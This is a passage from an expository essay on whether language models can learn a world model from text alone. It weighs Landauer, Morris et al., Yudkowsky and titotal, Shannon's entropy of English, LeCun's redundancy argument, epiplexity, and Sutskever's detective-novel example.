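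Thirty-six years later, the psychologist Thomas Landauer reached the same order of magnitude by studying people. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), he measured how quickly people take information into long-term memory and how quickly they lose it, and worked out how much they must have stored to perform as they do on memory tasks. All the methods gave about $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle considers this approach better than counting synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He points out that the brain is highly redundant, so having many synapses doesn't prove that all of them add to what it can remember.

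Landauer's figure works out to one bit a second over Hinton's $10^9$ seconds, the rate Hinton dismissed as useless. The two estimates are compatible because Landauer was measuring what people end up remembering and Hinton was estimating what it takes to set up the visual system. Landauer's methods may also miss much of what goes into skills such as balance. Still, the comparison implies that the brain has about 100,000 connections for each bit of memory. Landauer speculated that this surplus lets people retrieve facts so flexibly. If he was right, many connections are useful without each storing a separate bit.

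Researchers can measure the store of a language model much more directly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small networks, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each string contains $64\times\log_2 2048=704$ bits. Random strings have no patterns, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many bits it would still take to record the strings with the help of the trained network, and counted the saving as memory:

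$$\text{memory}=H(\text{strings})-H(\text{strings}\mid\text{network})$$

The amount memorized rose with the number of strings, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra bits held no retrievable information.

The number of bits a network stores per parameter depends on the set-up. An earlier study that Morris and colleagues cite found about 2. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the method on a different family of small networks and found about 0.8. All these figures are amounts that networks stored in practice, and better training might fit in more.

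Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that had trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store $2.9\times10^{10}$ bits. Its training text contained about $6\times10^{13}$ bits of new information, some 2,000 times as much. That is 7,500 bits per parameter, where Hinton asked for one. The model was limited by its capacity rather than by a lack of data, and had to leave out nearly all the information in its training text.

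The table sets these amounts side by side. It counts text at four bits a token and the optic nerves at LeCun's later rate.

| | Store or data | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| What an adult remembers | Store | $10^9$ |
| What a machine needs for the imitation game | Store | $10^9$ |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | Data | $2\times10^9$ |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters | Store | $2.9\times10^{10}$ |
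| One bit for each of $10^{14}$ connections | Data needed | $10^{14}$ |
| Public text, 30 trillion tokens | Data | $1.2\times10^{14}$ |
| Two optic nerves over four years | Data | $9\times10^{14}$ |

It would be a mistake to conclude that $10^9$ bits of text are enough to build a mind. The amount a learner stores can be far smaller than the amount of data it needs to find out what to store. Suppose someone wants to know how often a bent coin lands heads. With 2,500 tosses, the typical error is one percentage point:

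$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2500}}=0.01$$

The tosses produce about 2,500 bits of data, but the answer, a whole number between 0 and 100, takes only seven bits to write down. Similarly, a machine trained only on the *Britannica* would have twice as much data as Turing's figure but would almost certainly lose the imitation game. Turing's and Landauer's estimates suggest that the knowledge might fit into a small space, but they don't measure how much reading or watching it takes to acquire.

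The measurements do suggest that text could run short for a very large network. In the experiments with real text, networks memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and only then began to learn general patterns. Morris and colleagues think that a network with no room left has to find what different passages have in common. A network with as many parameters as Hinton's $10^{14}$ connections could hold, at 3.6 bits each, three times as much as all public text contains, so it might memorise all of it and never be forced to generalise. Its builders would then need more data, and video would be the obvious source.

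This may be the best version of the argument from scarcity, but it is about how large a text-trained network can usefully become. A much smaller network might still learn a world model from text. The prediction is also very uncertain. The largest network Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, and the imagined one has more than 60,000 times as many. AlexNet's designers also showed ways to control overfitting without new data.

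### Gravity from a falling apple

Hinton assumed a learner that starts with almost nothing and must set every connection from its input. Yudkowsky instead imagined a learner limited only by the laws of probability.

In Yudkowsky's parable *That Alien Message* (2008), stars across the galaxy begin to flicker in a pattern that reaches Earth at one bit a second. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture. The people of this Earth are much cleverer than we are, and after years of work their scientists have two main theories. Either the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The second picture, which arrives ten years after the first, fits the five-dimensional theory and looks nothing like the predictions from the leading automata. The scientists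 then begin to work out how the objects move. By the fourth picture, they know nearly all the physics they can learn from the message.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". The theory might not be its leading hypothesis, but it would be under serious consideration. A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

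He admits that one more bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Picking out one of $2^n$ equally likely theories therefore takes at least $n$ bits. Twenty bits can distinguish about a million theories, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. If the laws of physics are short enough to write on a page or two, the number of bits in three frames is no obstacle to finding them.

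But Yudkowsky mentions two further limits that matter more. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, used both points in a 2023 reply. He accepts that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. From two pictures of a slightly rotating apple, it could guess that the world has three dimensions and contains separate objects, and from a third it could see that objects can speed up. After that, each new frame quickly becomes less informative. Once the superintelligence knows that apples fall with constant acceleration, the 2,001st frame adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A better camera wouldn't help much either, just as a 400-megapixel photograph of a dark room shows no more than a low-resolution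 one.

The deeper problem is that the video doesn't contain the evidence for a theory of gravity. According to Newton, any two masses attract each other. The force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about $2.7\times10^{-12}$ newtons. In ten seconds, it would move each apple little more than a billionth of a metre if nothing else disturbed them. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because he made a mistake when dividing by the mass, but this doesn't affect his point.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. The webcam shows only two apples falling side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton.

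The machine would also have simpler explanations, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally or that the camera is on a spaceship that is speeding up. To prefer Newton's theory, it would have to assume there was an object out of view about $10^{25}$ times heavier than anything it could see. Preferring Einstein's would be harder still, because the evidence that distinguished it from Newton's came from the orbit of Mercury and from starlight passing close to the sun. At the end of his article, titotal reveals that the two pictures he asked readers to study, one of an apple and one of grass, were computer graphics. The programs that made them did not include either theory of gravity.

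The two writers partly disagree about what the claim is. titotal takes it to mean that the superintelligence would consider these theories probable, while Yudkowsky says only that it would consider general relativity. The weaker claim may be true, since Einstein started from the idea that gravity is hard to tell from acceleration in a spaceship. But a machine that can invent every simple theory of physics might have general relativity on its list before it sees any apples, in which case the theory would come from its ability to invent theories rather than from the three frames.

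On evidence, titotal has the stronger argument. Physicists discovered these laws by isolating one variable at a time, often with equipment built for the purpose. To measure the attraction between two balls, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram weight, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind. A superintelligence might do the reasoning far faster than people did, titotal says, but it would still need the experiments.

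Text has an advantage over the webcam as a source of evidence for general relativity, because physicists wrote their results down. A few thousand words can describe the evidence from Cavendish's balance, Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight, which a machine could not get from watching a million apples fall. Text may cover everyday physics less well, since people have much less reason to write down what happens when a cup rolls off a table.

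## Raw bits and learnable structure

LeCun's second premise is that the amount of data limits how much of the world a system can learn. Whether this is true depends on how one measures the amount. Suppose a machine can learn from three things: an hour-long video of television static, an hour-long video of an empty room, and a printed page that explains how pendulums work. There are at least four reasonable ways to measure how much information each holds, and they rank the three differently.

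### Four measures of the same data

The simplest is raw data, the number of bits that arrive, whatever they contain. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels takes 7.4 million bits, so at 30 frames a second an hour of video takes

$$7.4\times10^{6}\times30\times3{,}600\approx8\times10^{11}\ \text{bits}$$

The static and the empty room come to exactly the same total, about 100 gigabytes. A page of 3,000 letters takes 24,000 bits.

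Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record something after using every regularity in it. If each pixel of the static has a random colour, there are no regularities to use, and the entropy is as large as the raw data. The room takes far fewer bits, because one can store the first frame and add that it repeats for an hour, which takes little more than 7.4 million bits. (A real camera adds a faint random flicker, which could easily take more bits to record than the room itself.) English is also quite predictable, so the page takes only about 3,000 bits.

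Someone with a particular question in mind needs a narrower measure. If $Q$ is the answer and $X$ is the data, the data provide

$$I(Q;X)=H(Q)-H(Q\mid X)$$

bits about the question, which is the uncertainty beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the question is whether a heavier pendulum swings more slowly, and both answers seem equally likely at first. The page provides one bit (the answer is no), while the two hours of video provide none. If the question is what colour the walls are, only the video of the room is any help.

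Learnable structure consists of the regularities that a learner with limited computing power can extract and reuse. The static has none. A learner watching the room could pick up within a second or two that a still scene stays the same. The page gives a rule relating a pendulum's length to the time it takes to swing, which also applies to grandfather clocks and playground swings. But the page is useful only to a learner that can already read.

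| | Raw data (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Bits about the pendulum question | Learnable structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of static | $8\times10^{11}$ | $8\times10^{11}$ | 0 | None |
| An hour of an empty room | $8\times10^{11}$ | About $7\times10^{6}$ | 0 | Very little |
| A page about pendulums | 24,000 | About 3,000 | 1 | Plenty for a reader, hardly any for a beginner |

We could rely on Premise 2 if the amount of raw data predicted the amount of learnable structure, but in these three cases it doesn't. LeCun's figure for public text, about $10^{14}$ bytes, measures the amount of raw data.

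### Entropy of English

The figure of one bit per letter comes from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he began with tables of letter frequencies. If all 26 letters were equally common, each would carry 4.7 bits. Because some letters, like E, are common and others, like Q, are rare, the figure drops to 4.14 bits. It drops to about 3.3 if the two preceding letters are known. Nobody had tables for longer sequences, so Shannon asked people to guess the next letter instead.

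Shannon asked a volunteer to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter, and to keep guessing each character until they got it right. In one passage of 102 characters, 79 of the first guesses were correct. Shannon pointed out that a list of how many guesses each character took contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the volunteer could use it to reconstruct the text by making the same guesses. The list is mostly ones, so it takes few bits to record.

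If $q_i$ is the share of letters that an ideal guesser finds on the $i$-th guess, the entropy per letter $F$ lies between two limits:

$$\sum_i i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i\;\le\;F\;\le\;-\sum_i q_i\log_2 q_i$$

Shannon asked a volunteer to guess the next letter in a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the volunteer knew the previous 100 letters, 80 of the 100 first guesses were correct. From the guesses, Shannon calculated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, which he summarized as roughly one bit. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* later gave a similar range of 0.68 to 1.43 bits.

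At one byte per letter, $10^{14}$ bytes of text therefore have an entropy of about $10^{14}$ bits, or $1.25\times10^{13}$ bytes, an eighth of the raw total. Shannon's limits give a range of 0.6 to 1.3 times $10^{14}$ bits. Those limits are for ordinary literary English, and he found that people guessed letters somewhat less accurately in newspapers, scientific writing and poetry. Web text also includes other languages, computer code and many copies of the same pages, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

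But entropy is a poor measure of what there is to learn. Shannon's volunteers did well because, as he put it, anyone who speaks a language has an enormous implicit knowledge of its statistics. The one bit per character is what they couldn't predict even with that knowledge. A machine that starts with no knowledge of English needs about 4.75 bits per character for a 27-character alphabet, and what it learns from English is whatever lets it reduce that to one bit.

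Video has no comparably settled figure. A page of text is the same string of letters whoever copies it, but the amount of data in a video depends on the camera. Two cameras filming the same room produce different numbers of pixels, frames and shades, and a better camera always adds more, much of it noise. Shannon's guessing game doesn't work for video either, because nobody can guess the exact shade of a pixel. Researchers have to use neural networks instead, and a network's score gives only an upper bound on the entropy, because a better network might find regularities it missed.

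### LeCun's case for redundancy

An obvious objection to counting a child's visual data in bytes is that most of those bytes repeat earlier ones. LeCun answers this well in the post that Le reproduces, where he accepts that video is more redundant than text but argues that "redundancy is precisely what you need" for self-supervised learning.

In slides for a 2022 colloquium, LeCun (2022) described this as learning dependencies. Suppose a network sees the left half $A$ of a frame and has to predict the right half $B$. The most that $A$ can help is

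$$I(A;B)=H(A)+H(B)-H(A,B)$$

which is the information the two halves share, and that shared information is redundancy. With static it is zero, so the network can train for ever and learn nothing. In a film of a family at dinner, half a table gives away a lot about the other half, and one frame gives away a lot about the next. A critic who compresses the film to its entropy before counting has thrown away what LeCun wants the network to learn from.

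LeCun and his colleagues have also built working systems on this idea. In *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021), they gave two identical networks differently distorted versions of the same picture and trained them to produce matching outputs. The networks can do this by picking out what the versions share. They could also match perfectly by giving the same output for every picture, but they would then learn nothing about the pictures, so the researchers added a safeguard to prevent this.

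The video of the empty room has the same problem. It is more than 99.99 per cent redundant, but a learner gets hardly more from an hour of it than from the first few seconds. This kind of learning requires redundancy, but it also requires a variety of things to predict. Text is redundant too. Shannon estimated the redundancy of English at roughly 75 per cent.

LeCun's answer therefore defends video but weakens the argument from byte counts. Filming the dinner at 60 frames a second instead of 30 would double the bytes, and nearly all the new ones would be redundant, but a learner would gain very little. If predictable patterns are what matter, one would have to measure those patterns to show that a child has more to learn from than a language model does. Showing that the child receives as many bytes, or more, isn't enough.

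### A measure of learnable structure

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and New York University define epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") as the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

The definition starts with a practical task. Someone wants to send a dataset $X$ to a friend in as few bits as possible, and does it in two parts. The first part is a program $P$ that gives a probability to every possible dataset. The second is the data itself, in a code based on those probabilities that uses fewer bits for likelier data. A more elaborate program takes more bits to send but may shorten the code. The best program, $P^*$, minimises the total:

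$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_T}\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and $\mathcal{P}_T$ contains only programs that finish within $T$ steps. The two parts of the best description then give two measures:

$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, and $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to a learner with that much computing power.

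The time limit matters because computers can produce convincing static from a short secret key. If the key has 256 bits, the static has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, however long it runs, but a learner would have to search through $2^{256}$ keys to take advantage of this. Finzi and colleagues prove that when the generator is cryptographically secure, its output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, so no realistic learner can distinguish it from random static.

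The room also scores low, since a very short program can specify that every frame repeats the one before. More surprisingly, the page about pendulums scores low too. A model of English would save at most about 11,000 bits on 3,000 letters, and a program containing that model is far longer than that. With a trillion letters, the bits saved easily exceed the program's length, which is why epiplexity normally grows with the size of a dataset.

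The page scores differently for a learner that already has the program. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of epiplexity for such cases, and *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives an example from banking. A simulator can teach a model a lot about financial crises, but if the model is given the simulator's code, there can be far less structure left to discover in the simulator's output. Similarly, a machine that has understood the page has less to learn from a film of a pendulum, though it would still have to learn how to find the pendulum among the pixels.

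### Reading structure from a loss curve

Nobody can search through every possible program, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate how much each one absorbs. A network's loss is the number of bits it would need to encode the next token, given its prediction. As it learns, the loss falls. The simpler of the two estimates adds up how far the loss at each step lies above its final level:

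$$|P|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

$Z_i$ is the $i$-th piece of training data, $P_i$ is the network just before it sees that piece, and $P_M$ is the finished network. Suppose that during training a network needs 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits to encode four successive tokens, and the finished network would need 2 bits for each. The estimate is the sum of the excess bits, $3+1+0+0=4$. On a graph of loss over the course of training, this is the area between the curve and its final level.

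The loss never falls on static, so the area is zero. On the empty room, the loss drops at once and then stays flat, so the area is small. The area is large only if the loss keeps falling for a long time.

Finzi and colleagues found all three patterns in elementary cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under three rules that are equally short to write down. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, which the networks learned quickly. Rule 30 produces a pattern that looks random, and the networks made no progress on it. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in partly predictable ways. Its loss fell slowly, and its estimated structure was high.

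The area under the curve is a rough estimate and may not be an upper limit. A more rigorous method trains a "student" network on text or images generated by a "teacher" network, and counts only the bits needed to correct the student's predictions. This takes 2 to 10 times as long. The area under the curve is usually several times larger than the more rigorous estimate, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

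An experiment with chess is a more direct test of premise 2, because it changed how much networks learned without changing the amount of data. The researchers trained networks on games from the website Lichess, written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the final position followed by the moves. In Shannon's theory the order makes no difference to the total information, and he noted that English has the same entropy backwards. (One of his volunteers guessed almost as well in reverse, with 66 correct first guesses against 70.)

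The order affected how much the networks learned. Computing the final position from the moves is routine, but predicting the moves from the final position requires working out how the game could have got there. Networks that saw the position first had more difficulty predicting the data and learned more structure from it. After a little further training, they did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The number of bytes therefore doesn't fix how much a system learns, although for a given kind of data, the learnable structure still grows with the size of the dataset.

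### Text, chess and pictures

Finzi and colleagues then compared three kinds of data, using 5 billion tokens each of web pages (OpenWebText), chess games from Lichess and small pictures (CIFAR-5M). One caption in the paper gives 1 billion, but the main text and the method description both give 5 billion. The networks had up to 160 million parameters, and the computing limit was $6\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations.

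The web pages held the most structure, followed by the chess games and then the pictures, although the pictures held the most information in total. Structure was a small fraction of the information in all three. Over 99 per cent of the information in the pictures was random, at least to these networks, and consisted of details such as the exact shade of a pixel.

The pictures were a poor stand-in for what a child sees. They were grey and still, 32 by 32 pixels each, and the networks read them one pixel at a time from the top left corner. Five billion pixels make about 4.9 million such pictures. The comparison shows that a network can take in many more bits from pictures than from text and still learn less from them, but it can't show how much there is to learn from a moving, coloured world.

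### Extrapolating to a trillion tokens

The second comparison included video and was much larger, but the researchers calculated it instead of training new networks. They used scaling laws, formulas that other groups had fitted to the results of many training runs. For a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, the loss is

$$L=E+(D_0/D)^{\beta}+(N_0/N)^{\alpha}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the network and dataset became. The other constants describe how quickly the loss approaches $E$. Finzi and colleagues considered $\mathcal{D}=10^{12}$ tokens and $10^{25}$ FLOPs, about as much computing as Meta used to train its Llama 3 70B language model.

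With unlimited computing, the network's size stops mattering and the best amount of training data equals the size of the dataset. The area under the loss curve is then

$$S_\infty=\int_0^{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\frac{D_0}{u}\right)^{\beta}-\left(\frac{D_0}{\mathcal{D}}\right)^{\beta}\right]du=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,D_0^{\beta}\,\mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}$$

For text, the constants are $\beta=0.285$ and $D_0=1.49\times10^9$. The answer comes out in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits:

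$$\frac{0.285}{0.715}\,(1.49\times10^9)^{0.285}\,(10^{12})^{0.715}\approx6.2\times10^{10}\ \text{nats}\approx9.0\times10^{10}\ \text{bits}$$

For images of 32 by 32 pixels, they are $\beta=0.399$ and $D_0=1.95\times10^6$:

$$\frac{0.399}{0.601}\,(1.95\times10^6)^{0.399}\,(10^{12})^{0.601}\approx3.5\times10^{9}\ \text{nats}\approx5.0\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}$$

A trillion tokens of text therefore hold about 18 times as much structure as a trillion tokens of these images. At $10^{25}$ FLOPs the figure for text is roughly a tenth lower. The table gives the limits for all seven sets of constants in the paper. "Coded" images and video use vector quantisation, in which each token stands for a small patch of the picture instead of a single pixel value.

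| A trillion tokens of | Structure (billion bits) | Unpredictable part, $E$ (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 2.4 |
| Coded images, 32 × 32 | 14 | 4.8 |
| Coded images, 16 × 16 | 14 | 6.1 |
| Coded video | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Pixel images, 32 × 32 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Pixel images, 16 × 16 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Pixel images, 8 × 8 | 1.3 | 4.5 |

Finzi and colleagues write that images hold the least structure, but also that video holds less than images of the same resolution. The table shows that these claims are consistent, because images made of pixels rank at the bottom, while images coded in the same way as the video rank above it. The researchers suggest that video scores lower because successive frames are so alike. LeCun recommends this same redundancy, but by this measure it lowers the amount to learn per token.

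The last column shows that the entropy of images depends heavily on resolution. Going from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 pixels lowers the unpredictable part of each token by about a quarter, but the image has 16 times as many pixels, so its total entropy rises almost twelvefold. The figure for text is steadier. At about four letters per token, 2.4 bits per token is 0.6 bits per letter, which matches Shannon's lower limit.

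A per-token comparison may undervalue video, since there is so much of it. By the same formula, doubling the amount of text adds 64 per cent to its structure, while doubling the amount of video adds only 22 per cent. To match a trillion tokens of text, video would need about 6,700 times as many tokens. At 256 tokens per frame, 30 frames per second and the upload rate LeCun quotes, people add that much to YouTube in under a year. Matching all thirty trillion tokens of public text would take nearly 5,000 years of uploads. The formula can't be trusted this far beyond the data it was fitted to, but the calculation shows that a source with much more structure per token doesn't necessarily hold more in total.

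### Limits of the measure

The constants for images and video were published in 2020, and those for text in 2022. Finzi and colleagues corrected the 2020 constants for a difference in how the two groups counted parameters, but couldn't correct for six years of progress in learning from images. The formula also gives a higher score when the loss falls slowly. A slow fall may mean that the data are rich, as the researchers assume, or that the network is bad at learning from them.

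LeCun could reasonably say that the low scores for images support his case against predicting pixels. Replacing pixels with coded patches nearly triples the structure in 32 × 32 images. *How Far Should Tokenization Go?* (2026) argues more generally that two ways of dividing up data can preserve the same information, yet one can be easier for a limited network to predict. A better way of representing video might raise its score a great deal, perhaps above that of text.

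The score also depends on the learner's computing budget, and a larger budget can even lower it. In another experiment with Rule 54, networks at first absorbed more structure as their budget grew, presumably by learning how more of the moving shapes behave. Above a certain budget, working through the steps one by one became the better method. This needs only the short rule, so the measured structure fell abruptly. The physical world may be similar. Its basic laws are short, but no real machine could use them to work out, atom by atom, what a falling cup will do, so a learner with limited computing has to know how cups behave.

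Later papers have mostly treated epiplexity as a useful idea that needs additions. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes it as a static quantity that measures how much structure is available without considering how a learner extracts it. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that existing estimates don't provide a low-compute signal for guiding a network during training. *Video-Index* (2026) applies the idea to tests of video understanding. Shuffling a video's frames keeps every image but destroys their order, so a system that scores just as well on the shuffled video was probably not following the action.

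A larger limitation is that epiplexity doesn't depend on what the structure is about. The 90 billion bits in a trillion tokens of text might be mostly about spelling, grammar and people's opinions, and the score would be the same if they were all about falling cups. Finzi and colleagues stress that a network can absorb a lot of structure irrelevant to a given task. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a second version that measures how much a system has learned about a chosen feature of its surroundings, but it works only where a test provides that feature in measurable form.

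## Is language a thin slice of knowledge?

LeCun's third premise is that language records only a small part of human knowledge. He set it out most fully in *AI and the limits of language*, an August 2022 essay for the magazine Noema, written with Jacob Browning, a New York University researcher who works on the philosophy of AI. A Google engineer had recently declared that the company's chatbot, LaMDA, was a person. Browning and LeCun replied that such systems would never be much like us, and attributed this to the limits of language rather than to the AI.

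### The Noema essay

Their argument has three steps.

1. Language is a low-bandwidth channel, and a sentence by itself conveys little.
2. People understand each other anyway, because they share a non-linguistic understanding of the world.
3. Most human knowledge, and everything animals know, is non-linguistic.

Conclusion: systems trained on language alone are "doomed to a shallow understanding".

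Browning and LeCun give "the box was in the pen" as an example of a sentence that conveys little, where the pen could be for writing or for keeping a toddler in. Someone who knows how big boxes and pens are will probably choose the playpen. The essay also mentions research suggesting that what a child already knows about a topic matters more for reading comprehension than general reading strategies do.

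In support of the third step, they describe language as one of several ways to represent things. It works well for separate objects, their properties and the relations between them, but badly for irregular shapes, moving objects, the brushwork of a painting or the movements a surfer needs to stay on a wave. Pictures, maps and recordings handle some of these better, and trained neural networks can hold know-how. Each format also has things it can't represent. For example, no picture can show "Either Picasso or Twombly".

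Browning and LeCun accept that LLMs have some understanding. A puzzle has few right answers and countless wrong ones, so a system that regularly predicts the right ones must have learned some real skills. But they consider this understanding shallow, comparing it to that of a student who repeats a professor's jargon, and to a mirror that can reflect almost anything but is only a centimetre thick.

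The first step is the weakest. An isolated sentence may convey little, but a language model reads each sentence with the text around it, and Browning and LeCun themselves point out that a word like "carburetor" brings its context with it. A learner can also make up for low bandwidth by reading for longer. Yet they hold that a system trained on language would fall short even if it trained "from now until the heat death of the universe". That can be true only if there is essential knowledge that no amount of text contains. They do claim this, calling language "the wrong kind of thing", but that argument is not about bandwidth.

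They also confuse the source of knowledge with its form. They count trained neural networks among the non-linguistic ways of holding knowledge, and an LLM is a trained neural network. The knowledge it gains from sentences need not be stored as sentences.

Some of their evidence was about the models of the time. They wrote that LLMs had a memory span of about a paragraph and could explain long division without being able to do it. LeCun now accepts that LLMs are strong in mathematics, and models can now work with far more than a paragraph. More text and better engineering removed both limits, so neither came from language itself.

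The claim about animals has held up better. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist whose approach to AI differs from LeCun's, also argues that there is far more to intelligence than language, since young children and animals learn quickly and robustly without it. Such learning shows that a mind can acquire a world model without language, but not whether a mind could acquire one from language.

LeCun hasn't softened his view. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that AI systems manipulate language and "fool us into thinking they are smart".

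### Unwritten, unwritable or written in traces

"Language is a thin slice of knowledge" can mean that people have never written down some of what they know, that they cannot write it down, or that they have written it down only indirectly, so a reader would have to infer it. These claims have very different consequences for a text-only model.

Riding a bicycle is a good example of knowledge that most people never write down. To turn left, a rider first steers slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Most riders do this without knowing it. But physicists have written it down, along with the angle $\theta$ at which a rider has to lean in a steady turn:

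$$\tan\theta=\frac{v^2}{gr}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $r$ is the radius of the turn and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second on a bend with a 10-metre radius, the rider leans 14 degrees. At twice the speed, the rider would have to lean 46 degrees, and the tyres would probably slip.

A beginner who has memorised the formula will still fall off. She has to learn the timing and force of her own movements, which depend on her weight, her reflexes and her bicycle. A text-only model lacks this skill too, but it can use the formula to work out what will happen to a rider who takes a bend too fast. That is enough for a world model in the broad sense, though a robot would need more. (Even the skill is partly writable, since engineers have programmed robots to ride bicycles, and a program is text.)

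The feel of wet clay is a better candidate for knowledge that nobody can write down. A potter can feel differences that no words describe, and no description gives someone who has never touched clay the sensation of touching it. A 2023 essay in The Hedgehog Review endorses Browning and LeCun's argument and lists tacit and embodied knowing among the things language models can't capture, "however large".

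But the potter also learns something from the sensation, and much of that can be put into words. Clay that is too wet slumps, clay that is too dry cracks, and a thin wall needs stiffer clay than a thick one. Where words are too coarse, a writer can use numbers, such as the percentage of water by weight. In principle, anything a sensor can measure can be written as a list of numbers, which is how a computer stores a photograph. People rarely write that way, so ordinary text contains little of this detail. No text could supply the sensation itself, but a system doesn't need it to predict that a pot will collapse.

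When someone pushes a table, the cup on it usually moves too. Writers rarely explain this because every reader knows it. They do write that someone bumped the table and spilled the coffee, that people should clear a table before moving it, and that a magician can whip away a tablecloth and leave the dishes standing. A reader who had never seen a table could work out from enough such remarks that a cup goes along with a gentle push, that the liquid in it lags behind, and that a sudden jerk can leave the cup where it was. Experiments are needed to tell whether language models make such inferences, and researchers have tested them on very similar questions.

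Only one of the three claims, that some knowledge cannot be written down, supports the line about the heat death of the universe. Even if the other two are true, a text-only model could still learn more. Browning and LeCun's examples are mostly skills, such as surfing or playing an instrument. They show that text alone doesn't make someone skilful, but not that a reader can't learn from text to predict what a wave or a violin will do.

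### What it takes to predict text

Putting things into words compresses them in a way that can help a learner, though the essay treats this compression mainly as a loss. A person who writes "the cat knocked the cup off the table" has already found a cat, a cup and a table in a stream of changing light, and has judged that the cat caused the fall. A system learning from video would have to discover all of this itself. Text summarizes structure that people have already extracted from their senses, which may partly explain why Finzi and colleagues found so much learnable structure in it.

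People wrote their summaries of the world for other people, so they left out what they could expect readers to know, including most of what a toddler knows about cups.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks that a model can recover much of what the writers left out. In March 2023, when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, that text is "a projection of the world" and that to predict it very well, a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced it. Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) contains a transcript of the conversation.

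Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to say the murderer's name. Any suspect's name would be grammatical there, so a model has to work out who did it to predict the name well.

The example shows that predicting text can require understanding what the text is about, but the reward for that understanding can be small. If a model assigns equal probability to eight suspects, it needs $\log_2 8=3$ bits to encode the murderer's name. If it assigns 90 per cent probability to the right one, it needs only 0.15 bits. The whole novel might be 100,000 tokens long, or 240,000 bits at 2.4 bits a token, so solving the murder improves the model's score by only about one part in 84,000, and a model could become very good at predicting novels while rarely identifying the murderer.

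Sutskever could fairly answer that keeping track of who knew what, and who was where, helps predict thousands of other words in the book. But a model may also have easier ways to predict the murderer's name. The murderer in such novels is seldom the most obvious suspect, and the model's training data may include a review that gives away the ending. Detective novelists also make sure that all the clues are on the page, while nobody takes the same care to write down how tables behave physically.

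An early OpenAI experiment that Sutskever describes in the same conversation gives his view some support. Researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews and found a single unit in it that tracked whether the review was favourable. The researchers had not trained it to detect opinions, but a customer's opinion affects which words come next, so representing that opinion helped with prediction.

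Sutskever told Huang that a network learns additional things from images "which are not captured in text", but he described the relation between text and vision as "more of an exchange rate" than a matter of possible and impossible. Something that is hard to learn from the billion or so words a person hears in a lifetime may be easier to learn from trillions. Text-only networks learn that red is more like orange than like blue, for example, and Sutskever thinks such visual information "slowly leaks in through text". Browning and LeCun, by contrast, argue in their essay that no amount of text would be enough.

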